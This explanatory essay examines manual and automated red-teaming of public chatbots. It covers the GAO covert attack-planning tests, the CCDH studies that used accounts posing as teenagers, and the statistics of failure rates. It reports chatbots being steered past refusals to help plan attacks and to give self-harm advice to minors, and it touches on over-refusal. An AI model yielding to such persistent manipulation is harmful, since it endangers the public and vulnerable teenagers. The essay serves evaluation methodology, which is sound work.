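# Automated and Manual Probing of Deployed Chatbots: Ethics and Evidence

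## What it means to probe a deployed chatbot by hand or by machine

Probing a chatbot means sending it messages to find out where it fails. Researchers, journalists, government auditors and curious customers all do this to products that anyone can open in a browser, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some type every message by hand, while others write software that sends thousands of messages overnight or have a second AI model compose them. Trying to make the system misbehave is called red-teaming, a term the US military used as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six AI red-teaming exercises, most of them at AI companies, and found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, how to organise it or how to judge the result.

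In a hypothetical example, a garden furniture shop has told its website's chatbot never to take more than 10% off a price. A tester wants to know whether a customer can persuade it to offer half price.

In manual probing, a person writes each message after reading the last reply. For example, a tester opens ten conversations with a chatbot. When flattery doesn't work, she tries a complaint about a late delivery, and in the eighth conversation the chatbot offers her a table at half price. In automated probing, software sends the messages, either from a fixed list or as another model writes them. The same tester writes a short program that opens 10,000 conversations, and 100 of them end in a half-price offer. More elaborate set-ups run in a loop. One model writes an attempt, the chatbot answers, and another model scores the answer. The first model then uses the score to revise the attempt and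 sends it again. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) describes such loops in general terms.

Many testers combine manual and automated probing. In hybrid probing, a person devises an approach and software repeats or varies it. For example, a tester might take a delivery complaint that has already worked and have software send it in 10,000 rewordings. Purpura and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which software proposes attacks and people discard the weak ones.

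### The product and the model inside it

The shop almost certainly rents its model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic through an API, the paid programming interface that software uses to send requests to a model. The shop then adds a system prompt (standing instructions, which here include the 10% rule), input and output filters, rules about accounts, and perhaps a memory of past orders. The deployed chatbot is the model together with these additions. A tester who buys her own API access to the same model and asks it for cheap furniture will learn very little about the shop, because her requests don't include the shop's rule.

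The AI companies' own products have the same two layers. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *System prompts*, Claude's website and apps begin every conversation with a system prompt. The company revises this prompt from time to time, and the revisions do not apply to the API.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine standard tests to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through each company's API and website, using fresh chats with memory switched off. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated runs of the same question agreed more often. The gap varied widely by model and test. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API on a test of whether a model sides with the user in both of two opposite versions of the same quarrel.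 For some other combinations of model and test, scores were higher on the website.

To test whether hidden system prompts explained the gap between website and API results, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' prompts to their API requests. The average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the website and API ran exactly the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves. An outsider cannot see which cause is at work, and in either case the API result does not accurately measure the product.

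Chatbot products can also change independently of their APIs. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracks how strongly chatbots validated pseudo-science. The web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, settled at a score of 71 in one round of tests. Three months later, thirteen of fifteen runs scored 0, and the other two scored 40 and 42. The API's score stayed at about 75, so a tester using only the API would have missed the change.

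Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that API measurements cannot support claims about chatbots' effects on society, because ordinary users have long conversations with a product that has a memory. That seems right for claims about users, but large tests are still easier to run through the API, and it is often the right choice for questions about the model itself.

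### One failure and a rate of failure

Monday's half-price table is an existence finding. One saved conversation is enough to prove that the failure can happen under stated conditions. Tuesday's 100 in 10,000 is a failure rate, the share of a defined set of attempts, conversations or users in which the failure occurs. Researchers usually call this the attack success rate when the attempts are deliberately hostile. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They separate red-teaming as an "existence proof" from red-teaming as measurement, and direct their statistical demands mainly at the measurements.

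The two are connected by simple arithmetic. If each conversation has probability p of producing the failure, it has probability 1 − p of staying clean. If the conversations are independent of one another, all n of them stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore:

chance of at least one failure in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, in ten conversations and over 99% in 500. If the tester had stopped on Monday after ten conversations without a failure, she would have had little reason to call the chatbot safe, because about nine in ten testers would get the same result from a chatbot that gives away furniture in 1% of conversations. When someone runs 500 conversations and publishes one bad transcript, readers need to know how many were run, because even at this low rate at least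 one failure was almost certain.

In the example, the tester found her failure within ten tries. She may have been lucky, or she may have been good at it, because p depends as much on how the tester asks as on the chatbot. A person who adapts to each reply may have a far higher p than her own script.

The assumption that attempts are independent may not hold here. The chatbot may remember the tester, the shop may update it halfway through the run, and the messages in a script tend to resemble one another. This resemblance can distort the estimate most. If one of 100 wordings always works and the other 99 never do, a wording picked at random has a 1% chance of success. Repeating that wording 500 times still leaves a 1% chance of any success, not the roughly 99% that independence would give, because all the repetitions succeed or fail together.

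Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this in practice. They put 100 harmful requests to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models and varied the settings that control how random the replies are. The average chance of success on a single try stayed at around 20% for most settings. But as the replies became more random, more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small chance, so a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

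They also re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method had scored 89% and a rival 31%. The first score was based on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the second was based on a single reply. A request that works one time in a hundred would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap between the two scores cannot show which method is better.

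Somebody must also decide which conversations failed. The tester can read ten transcripts herself, but for 10,000 she will want software to do the reading, and its mistakes go straight into the rate:

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of clean conversations wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the software catches 95 of the 100 conversations that contain a real half-price offer and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 clean ones, it will report 293 failures. That is a rate of nearly 3%, when the true rate is 1%, and about two-thirds of the reported failures will be false. When failures are rare, even a small error rate on clean conversations can produce more false reports than real ones.

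Making more attempts also doesn't widen the range of harms being tested. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation searches a fixed list of harms better than people do but cannot detect what the list leaves out. In a small experiment, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests in English to Llama-3.1-8B, another Meta model, and got no unsafe replies. Machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe replies in 375. The numbers are small, and another model graded the replies without native speakers to check it, so the percentages deserve little weight. The pattern is still a warning for the furniture shop, because a script that writes only in English will miss any weakness in Tagalog, however long it runs.

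### Where the two methods come from

People had long tested language models by hand, sometimes with software to help them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the writing of test questions. The DeepMind team had one language model produce half a million questions by continuing a numbered list, put the questions to a chatbot that ran on the company's Gopher model, and used a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to pick out offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. It had learned from conversations in which paid workers baited earlier chatbots, so the process still relied partly on people. Perez and colleagues cautioned that a clean result would show low risk only on the kind of question tested.

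Six months later, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described manual testing at scale. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for a fee, to make an AI assistant behave badly. They produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people. Some workers filled in the same template repeatedly, which is effectively automation. Developers now combine people and software. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's use of manual, automated and mixed approaches, and notes that automated attackers produce many examples but often repeat known tactics or invent new ones that do not work.

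### From ten conversations to ten thousand

Both 2022 teams tested models that belonged to their own companies. When an outsider tests a public product instead, the number of conversations she runs affects what the test proves, who bears the cost, how the provider interprets the traffic, and what she owes to other people.

Because each conversation is cheap, it is easy to underestimate the total cost. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. If a conversation uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, ten conversations cost 56 cents and 10,000 cost $560. A tester who uses the API pays this herself. If she uses the shop's website, the shop or its chatbot supplier pays, and neither agreed to the test.

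To a shop, ten conversations with its chatbot look like a customer haggling, but ten thousand at machine speed look like an attack or a competitor copying the price list. The shop cannot tell from its logs that the prober means well. The provider may also have a rate limit (a cap on requests in a given time) and terms of service that forbid automated access, so a question that is ordinary use when typed by hand may be a breach of contract when sent by a script.

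Running many scripted conversations can also slow the chatbot for real customers, and if the shop passes odd conversations to its staff, they have to read them. Manual testing puts more of the burden on the testers, who spend hours with unpleasant material. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers about this beforehand and surveyed transcript reviewers about how the work made them feel. For automated testing, the main courtesy is to send queries slowly. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit. At that pace, the furniture shop's 10,000 conversations, at one message each, would take 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

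## The Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks inside the United States. They posed as ordinary users and did not tell the companies about the tests. After less than 12 hours of testing on each platform, all four chatbots had supplied information that could help a real attacker. GAO published the findings in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814) on 18 November 2026.

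GAO was running covert tests long before ChatGPT existed. *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes how its investigators used counterfeit documents to carry radioactive material across the country's northern and southern borders. One crossing was enough to show that the border checks could fail, without an estimate of what share of smugglers would get through. The chatbot tests rely on the same reasoning.

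### How the auditors worked

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO to look into malicious uses of commercially available AI. The auditors used survey and web-traffic data to pick four popular US platforms and randomly assigned two of them to each of two scenarios, as MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). One scenario was a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO tested each platform once.

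Every platform at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. GAO's investigators got past these safeguards with what they describe as common techniques. They did not publish their prompts, and they labelled the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

Some safeguards took effect late. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Deleting an answer does not remove copies the user has already saved. A late suspension could still be useful if the company also alerts the police, which Hassan wants companies to do.

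The auditors then checked the plans through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed that both kinds of attack would work, as FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The auditors also found that some maps were wrong, some answers overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. GAO judged whether the information could assist planning and called the plans "largely viable", but it did not claim that an attack would succeed. For safety, it modified some of the checks and left some instructions untested.

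Such careful checking is an advantage of small manual tests. GAO could take each of its four plans to a specialist and then visit the site. Nobody could do that for 10,000 plans, so a large automated test has to rely on software to decide which outputs are dangerous, and the software may count a confident but useless answer as a success. Even careful checkers can overstate their results, though. *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that Walsh said the two explosives plans were free of hallucinations (facts that a model has made up). But the mistaken date seems to come from one of those plans, because *A Weak First Lock* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) attributes the exact dates to them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions.

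### What four successes prove

Each test shows that one chatbot, as the company sold it that spring, could give useful attack information to a user who kept trying. In a GAO video interview reported by FedScoop, Walsh said that the companies are not fully in control of their products, and a single success is enough to support that claim.

Four tests are too few to establish a failure rate or rank the chatbots. MeriTalk reported that when Anthropic raised this, GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons among platforms. With one test per platform, one cannot separate the quality of a chatbot's safeguards from the effects of chance or the investigator's skill. Any statistical bounds on the failure rate would be too wide to be of much use.

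The scenarios make comparison harder still, because two platforms faced a different task from the other two. The auditors assigned the scenarios at random, which kept them from giving an easier task to a platform they favoured. But if companies guard information about explosives more closely than information about the grid, a platform could look weaker only because it drew the grid scenario. A fair comparison would test all four platforms on both scenarios several times. Ten repeats would mean 80 tests and, at up to 12 hours each, as many as 960 hours.

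The four-out-of-four result is at most a 100% failure rate against investigators who could keep trying for much of a day, and it is weak evidence of what happens in a typical conversation. Hassan went beyond the test results when she said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. Her claim assumes a terrorist about as capable as GAO's staff, who drew on outside sources and their own experience when they put the plans together. GAO itself cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a practised attacker might need less time than the auditors did, and a clumsy one might give up.

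### Three bad responses in 325

OpenAI described its part of the tests very differently. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, and FedScoop reported that the company found three that fell short of its policies. If both figures come from the same review, the failure rate was about 0.9%.

Walsh recalled a similar discussion with a company he did not name. Its representatives had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third produced benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" FedScoop quoted him as saying. But the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

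OpenAI and GAO can both be right, because OpenAI counts responses and GAO counts whole tests. If the tester at the furniture shop sends 325 messages and receives three half-price offers, the shop can truthfully say that its chatbot followed the discount rule 99% of the time, even though she can still buy the table at half price.

A 0.9% rate of bad responses is also less reassuring given how quickly one person can collect responses by hand. If all 325 responses came within the 12 hours, the investigator received one roughly every two minutes, a pace a person can manage without software. At that pace, a bad response would appear about once every four hours on average.

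The 0.9% figure is the average rate of bad responses per message in one hostile session. The formula for independent attempts does not apply to it, because the investigators chose each message after reading the last reply, and the three bad responses may have come one after another in the same conversation. The figure also does not describe ordinary users, who do not spend hours trying to get a chatbot to plan an attack. Assessing the risk from a persistent attacker requires knowing how often whole sessions succeed, and the investigators ran only one session with ChatGPT.

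OpenAI and GAO also used different standards. OpenAI checked each response against its own policies, while GAO asked whether the information would help an attacker. A harmless fact about a public place can comply with OpenAI's policies and still be useful in planning an attack. GAO said the information was not new and that the platforms' contribution was to combine it quickly. If the danger lies in the combination, reviewing responses one at a time could miss part of it.

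### What the chatbots added

IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI also objected to GAO's evidence, saying GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators supplied, found elsewhere or worked out themselves. GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

OpenAI's objection is fair, and GAO's reply only partly answers it. A chatbot that repeats dangerous information the user has just typed has taught the user nothing. By contrast, if a shop's chatbot agrees to a half-price deal, the shop loses money even if the customer suggested the price. GAO could settle much of the dispute without publishing anything dangerous by counting the elements of each plan and stating how many first appeared in a chatbot's reply.

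Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had not compared the chatbots with anything else. An investigator using a search engine for a day might have found the same material. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a tool adds to what a person could do without it. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

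That answer is hard to reconcile with the short summary on GAO's website, which states that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim about speed is quite plausible, since people use chatbots every day to gather and organise scattered information, but the auditors had no comparison group with which to measure it.

Measuring it would take two groups of people with similar skills and the same task. One group would use a chatbot and the other only web search, and experts would score the plans without knowing which group had written them. In its simplest form:

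uplift = average score with the chatbot − average score with search alone

The researchers could use the same method to compare how long each group took. But the experiment would involve asking dozens of people to plan mass murder, so auditors might understandably choose not to run it themselves.

Anthropic's objection weakens the claim that chatbots make attacks easier much more than it weakens the claim that the safeguards failed. The companies meant their chatbots to refuse this kind of help whether or not the same facts are in a library, and GAO's investigators still got it.

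### Newer models and paid accounts

Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the tests had taken place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT, as Tom's Guide reported in *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Google made a similar point about Gemini.

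The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Some delay is unavoidable in an audit like this one. The results cover the models available to the public in the spring and do not show how the autumn's models would behave.

OpenAI replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. It said the new model also refused the prompts that had led to the three bad responses. GAO did not verify these results. Even if they are accurate, a replay is an easier test than a fresh investigation, because GAO's investigators had adapted their messages to the old model's replies and would have tried something else if those messages had failed. Another investigator with another 12 hours might find prompts that get bad responses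 from the new model.

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, raised a different problem. GAO had used paid accounts based in the US, and the company told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to different accounts and treats these as a lower risk than free or foreign ones. The same messages might therefore have met more resistance from a free account or from one abroad. This is a question of representativeness, or how closely the tested accounts match those of the users a claim is about. If two types of account fail at different rates, the overall rate depends on the mix:

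overall rate = (share of attempts from paid US accounts × their failure rate) + (share from other accounts × their failure rate)

For example, suppose that attempts succeed 10% of the time from paid US accounts and 2% of the time from all others, and that one attempt in 20 comes from a paid US account. The overall success rate is then 2.4%. An auditor who tested only paid US accounts would report 10%, about four times the overall rate.

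The average matters less if attackers can choose their accounts. Someone who learns that a paid US subscription brings lighter moderation can buy one, and the 10% figure then describes that person's chances fairly well. SpaceXAI's reply is a good reason not to apply GAO's results to every Grok user, but it does little to address the risk from attackers in the US who can pay for a subscription. Testing the same scenario from several kinds of account would show how much protection the stricter rules provide and whether users can avoid them by paying.

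### The cost of withholding the prompts

GAO kept its prompts secret because publishing them could help others use them to do harm. That is a strong reason for secrecy, but secrecy also makes the findings harder to check. Anthropic did not deny that persistent people can get harmful answers from a chatbot by lying about their purpose, but AP reported that the company told GAO it could not verify the findings. In an October letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it "reproduce the results and potentially use them to strengthen our safeguards".

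A company in that position cannot easily tell whether its safeguards failed in a known way or a new one, and it cannot check whether a later update fixed the problem. OpenAI was better placed because it had the requests it needed for its replay, which either GAO had shared or OpenAI had found in its own records. Either way, a provider could study the prompts without making them public.

*Investigative Operations* describes GAO's established practice of holding a "corrective action briefing" after a test, at which investigators tell officials at the tested organisation about the operation, share the results and suggest remedies where necessary. The natural equivalent here would be to give each AI company the full transcripts from its own platform. This would add little risk, because the conversations took place on the company's own service. The company might block only the exact wordings and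 declare the problem solved, but it could at least start work on a fix.

If GAO shared the transcripts with the companies, outsiders would still have to trust either GAO or a company with a product to sell. An independent laboratory could examine the transcripts in confidence and rerun the prompts, but it would have to do so before the company withdrew that version of the model, which can happen within months.

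Because the published findings use anonymous labels, nobody outside the process can check whether SpaceXAI's point about accounts helps explain Grok's result, and customers cannot learn which product gave which answers. But naming the products would have encouraged newspapers to rank the four companies on one test each, and GAO was right to avoid that.

### Who has to read the plans

The work was hard on the people who did it. Walsh told Cybernews that "sleep was lost due to this work" and that sober silence was at times the only possible reaction. His colleagues had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish and decided to do so. Walsh compared staying quiet to putting one's head in the sand.

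His remarks are one official's account of one investigation and do not show how often this kind of testing causes lasting distress. But GAO produced only four plans, and other testers have handled far more material. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 crowdworkers wrote most of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each.

A manual tester has to imagine what an attacker would want and keep asking for it, sometimes for hours. Automation can take over this work, as in Perez and colleagues' experiment at DeepMind, where a language model wrote the prompts. But their classifier flagged 18,444 replies as offensive, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 154 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read them all.

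Reviewers of attack plans would also need to be experts. If software repeated GAO's test 1,000 times and obtained 100 plans, the specialists who looked at GAO's four would have 25 times as many to judge for viability. A team can reduce that work by having software sort the plans and showing the specialists only a random sample, but the smaller the sample, the less the team will know about the software's mistakes.

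## Tests from accounts posing as teenagers

GAO ran one test on each platform and published no failure rates. Campaign groups and journalists usually want a failure rate, and they often measure it using accounts that claim to belong to children. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Torney (2025), of the family media charity Common Sense Media, described tests of leading chatbots from "teen-modeled accounts" on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Two investigations by another nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, include enough detail to check what their percentages mean. Meta objected to a third investigation, by the Wall Street Journal, saying that such tests do not reflect how people use its chatbots.

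### Eighteen attack scenarios on ten chatbots

In November and December 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violent attacks. According to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*, they claimed to be 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, and two apps for chatting with invented characters, Character.AI and Replika. The results came out in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*.

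Each conversation opened with two messages that hinted at violence, such as a grudge followed by a question about past attackers. Two requests for help came next, one about a location and one about a weapon. MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026), a repost of a story by the news site Rappler, gives nine scenarios for each country. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reported that the researchers tried each combination twice. With 18 scenarios across two countries, two requests per scenario and two trials of each, every chatbot gave 72 scored responses, for a total of 720 across ten chatbots.

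The researchers sorted the responses into three groups. A chatbot "assisted" if it gave information the user could act on, for example about a weapon, a shop or a target. It "refused" if it said it would not help and gave nothing useful. A response was "not actionable" if the chatbot tried to help but its answer was irrelevant or too vague to use.

Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, Claude in 49 of 72 responses (68%) and My AI in 54%. The other six all assisted in more than half of their responses. Claude, the best performer, still helped a supposed attacker in 22 responses (31%), according to Voronoi (2026), a site that publishes data graphics. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of responses, so it must sometimes have done so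 without refusing. Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence in seven cases.

Many of the requests would be harmless in another conversation, such as a parent looking up a school map or a cook asking where to buy knives. *Killer Apps* mainly measures whether a chatbot connects a late question with earlier ones. That is sensible, but the scoring has no penalty for refusing an innocent user, so a chatbot that refused to discuss maps or knives with anyone would score very well. Asking the same closing questions after harmless openings would show which chatbots refused because of the earlier messages and which refuse those questions in any context.

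Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft also said it had made fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its product's disclaimers. As with GAO's tests, only repeating the tests could show whether the newer versions were safer. NDTV reported that the researchers did not know how Claude, their best performer, would behave if they tested it again, because Anthropic had since dropped a longstanding safety pledge.

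### From three conversations to 1,200 responses

The Center for Countering Digital Hate had tested ChatGPT on its own the previous summer. Its report, *Fake Friend* (2025), describes three free accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old in the United States. The researchers invented a girl with depression, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each character, based on what they knew of teenagers with similar problems.

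In the first stage, researchers manually worked through each list in a recorded conversation of up to two hours. They also followed some of ChatGPT's suggestions for what to ask next, and when it refused a request, they tried simple excuses for asking. They labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. ChatGPT gave its first harmful advice on self-harm within two minutes of registration and had written a suicide plan within 65 minutes.

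Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of conversations between ChatGPT and accounts posing as teenagers. Their story, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reported that ChatGPT usually gave warnings and then provided detailed plans. OpenAI said it was still refining the chatbot.

These conversations showed that ChatGPT could give harmful responses, but the Center also wanted to know how often it did, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. In the second stage, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times and labelled all 1,200 responses by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Labelling by hand avoids the errors of automatic scoring, although people can also disagree about what is harmful.

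The researchers judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. The rate was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm. Nearly half of the harmful responses also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

The prompts vary widely in seriousness. Some ask for details of suicide methods, while one asks which foods relieve stress and another whether steroids make you taller. An average over these prompts depends heavily on which ones are included. Leaving out the ten mildest would probably have changed the figure, and nobody could say which list was correct.

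### What twenty repeats add

Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, called the harmful outputs "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". The 53% is less precise than the large number of responses suggests, because repeating the same prompts is like asking 60 people the same question 20 times each rather than polling 1,200 people.

Statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with a number called the design effect:

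design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses to each prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0, two responses to one prompt are no more alike than responses to two different prompts. If ρ is 1, each prompt always gives the same result. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would give the same information about the overall rate.

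Suppose ρ is 0.5. With 20 repeats, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,200 responses provide as much information as about 114 independent ones.

The real figure is probably lower. According to the appendix to *Fake Friend*, only 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful response in any of their 20 runs through the API. Those 36 prompts produced 720 responses, of which 638 (89%) were harmful. A typical prompt therefore produced harmful responses either nearly every time or never.

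These counts are enough to work out a minimum for ρ, which is roughly the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ ≈ variance between prompts ÷ total variance

For yes-or-no results, the total variance is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, or 0.532 × 0.468 = 0.249. The differences between prompts are smallest if all 36 failing prompts failed at the same rate, 88.6%. The variance within prompts is then (36 ÷ 60) × 0.886 × 0.114 = 0.061, which leaves 0.188 between them. The between-prompt share of the variance is therefore 0.188 ÷ 0.249 = 0.76, and a small correction for the limited number of prompts and repeats lowers it to about 0.75.

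With ρ at 0.75, the design effect is 15.25 and the effective sample size is about 79. It would be 60 if each prompt had either always failed or never failed. The Center's 1,200 responses therefore provide about as much information as 60 to 79 independent ones. If all 1,200 had been independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 79, it is about 11 points, which gives a range of roughly 42% to 64%.

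More repeats would hardly have helped. If the researchers had sent each prompt 1,000 times, they would have had 60,000 responses to read and an effective sample size of 80. Sending 600 different prompts twice each would have taken the same amount of reading as the original test, and at the same ρ, those 1,200 responses would be worth about 686 independent ones. However, it is difficult to write 600 prompts that differ in substance, and simply rewording the original 60 would lose most of the gain.

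The repeats do show that a bad answer to one of the 36 prompts was usually not a fluke, and that a second teenager who sent the same words would probably get a similar answer. Ahmed was right to call the failures reproducible. His claim of statistical significance is harder to interpret, because the 53% is not compared with anything.

The margin of error is also calculated as if the 60 prompts were a random sample of what vulnerable teenagers ask, but the Center chose them deliberately.

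The same calculation applies to the comparison of chatbots in *Killer Apps*, where each chatbot gave four responses per scenario. If ρ is again 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and each chatbot's 72 responses are equivalent to about 29 independent ones. Claude's refusal rate was 14 points higher than My AI's, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 25 points, so the results don't show which of the two refuses more often. Comparing them scenario by scenario might narrow the margin somewhat. Claude assisted in 31% of responses and Perplexity in all of them, a gap much too large to be explained by chance.

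### What the API leaves out

*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a short public summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, states that the Center "repeated each test 20 times using the API". This is not quite right, because the Center repeated the prompts without the accounts and conversations around them.

An API request does not include the date of birth on a ChatGPT account, and only one of the 60 prompts mentions a specific age. Some of the others contain hints, such as a reference to school or parents, but many could have come from an adult. The 53% is therefore better read as the model's failure rate with a user of unknown age. An answer about mixing alcohol and cannabis may be reasonable for an adult and quite wrong for a 13-year-old, so the Center judged many of the answers by a standard for teenagers when nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was one.

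The Center found that ChatGPT was less safe on the website, where it had the user's registered age, than through the API. In the recorded website conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) led to a harmful response, against 36 through the API. The API count includes any prompt that led to a harmful response at least once in 20 tries. A single pass through the list would have produced about 32 harmful responses on average (53%), which is a fairer figure to compare with the website's.

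The researchers tried to match the ChatGPT website by using the API model closest to the one behind it. They suggested that ChatGPT's system prompt might make it more compliant, but the way they used the website may also explain the difference. Their conversations there had a history, and they asked follow-up questions and got round refusals with excuses. They noted that ChatGPT's use of earlier messages and its memory of past chats seemed to make this easier.

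Wang and colleagues, who used fresh chats with memory off, found an average gap of only 6.5 points in either direction. They measured different things on different models, so the comparison with the Center's 22 points is rough, but it suggests that the conversations account for much of the Center's gap. To check this, the Center could send each of the 60 prompts to the website in a fresh chat and replay its full conversations through the API. If the fresh chats lowered the website's rate to around 53%, the conversations would be the likely cause of the gap. If the replayed conversations failed less often than the originals, the product's own settings would be the more likely cause.

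*Killer Apps* contains another hint that the product matters. Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as a "wrapper" for ChatGPT, meaning that Snapchat adds its own name and instructions to OpenAI's technology. Yet My AI refused more than half of the requests, while ChatGPT assisted with more than half. The two may have run different versions of the model, but if they ran the same one, no API test of that model could have been right about both products.

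The evidence in *Fake Friend* is strongest where its two stages produced similar results. The manual conversations show that a user registered as 13 could get dangerous advice from ChatGPT, and the API responses show that the underlying model gave similar advice many times.

### Is the use "manufactured"?

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had held sexual conversations with test accounts posing as minors. Meta replied that this use of the product was "manufactured". Any company could raise the same objection to the Center's tests, which also used invented teenagers.

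One complaint is that testers push a chatbot until it gives in. This is a reasonable objection to the manual stage of *Fake Friend*, in which the researchers responded to refusals with excuses, although a determined teenager might do the same. It applies much less to the API stage, where more than half of the responses were harmful even though each prompt was a single message.

The other version is that hardly any real teenagers behave like the testers. This is a claim about how often people make risky requests, and it can be true even if the chatbot handles those requests badly. Leaving aside harmful answers to innocent questions, the two are related as follows:

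share of all responses that are harmful = (share of responses that answer risky requests) × (failure rate on risky requests)

The reported rate of harmful responses depends on which responses are counted. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users who each receive 100 responses a month. If one response in 1,000 answers a risky request, and half of those are harmful, teenagers receive 50,000 harmful responses a month. The company can say that only 0.05% of its responses to teenagers are harmful, while a campaign group that counts only responses to risky requests can say that the chatbot fails half the time.

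Neither figure measures how many teenagers are affected. If the harmful responses all went to different people, one user in 20 received one that month. If they went to a small group who kept coming back, 1,000 teenagers might have received 50 each. The company's figure would be 0.05% in both cases, though the second is arguably more worrying because those users may be the ones in the most danger.

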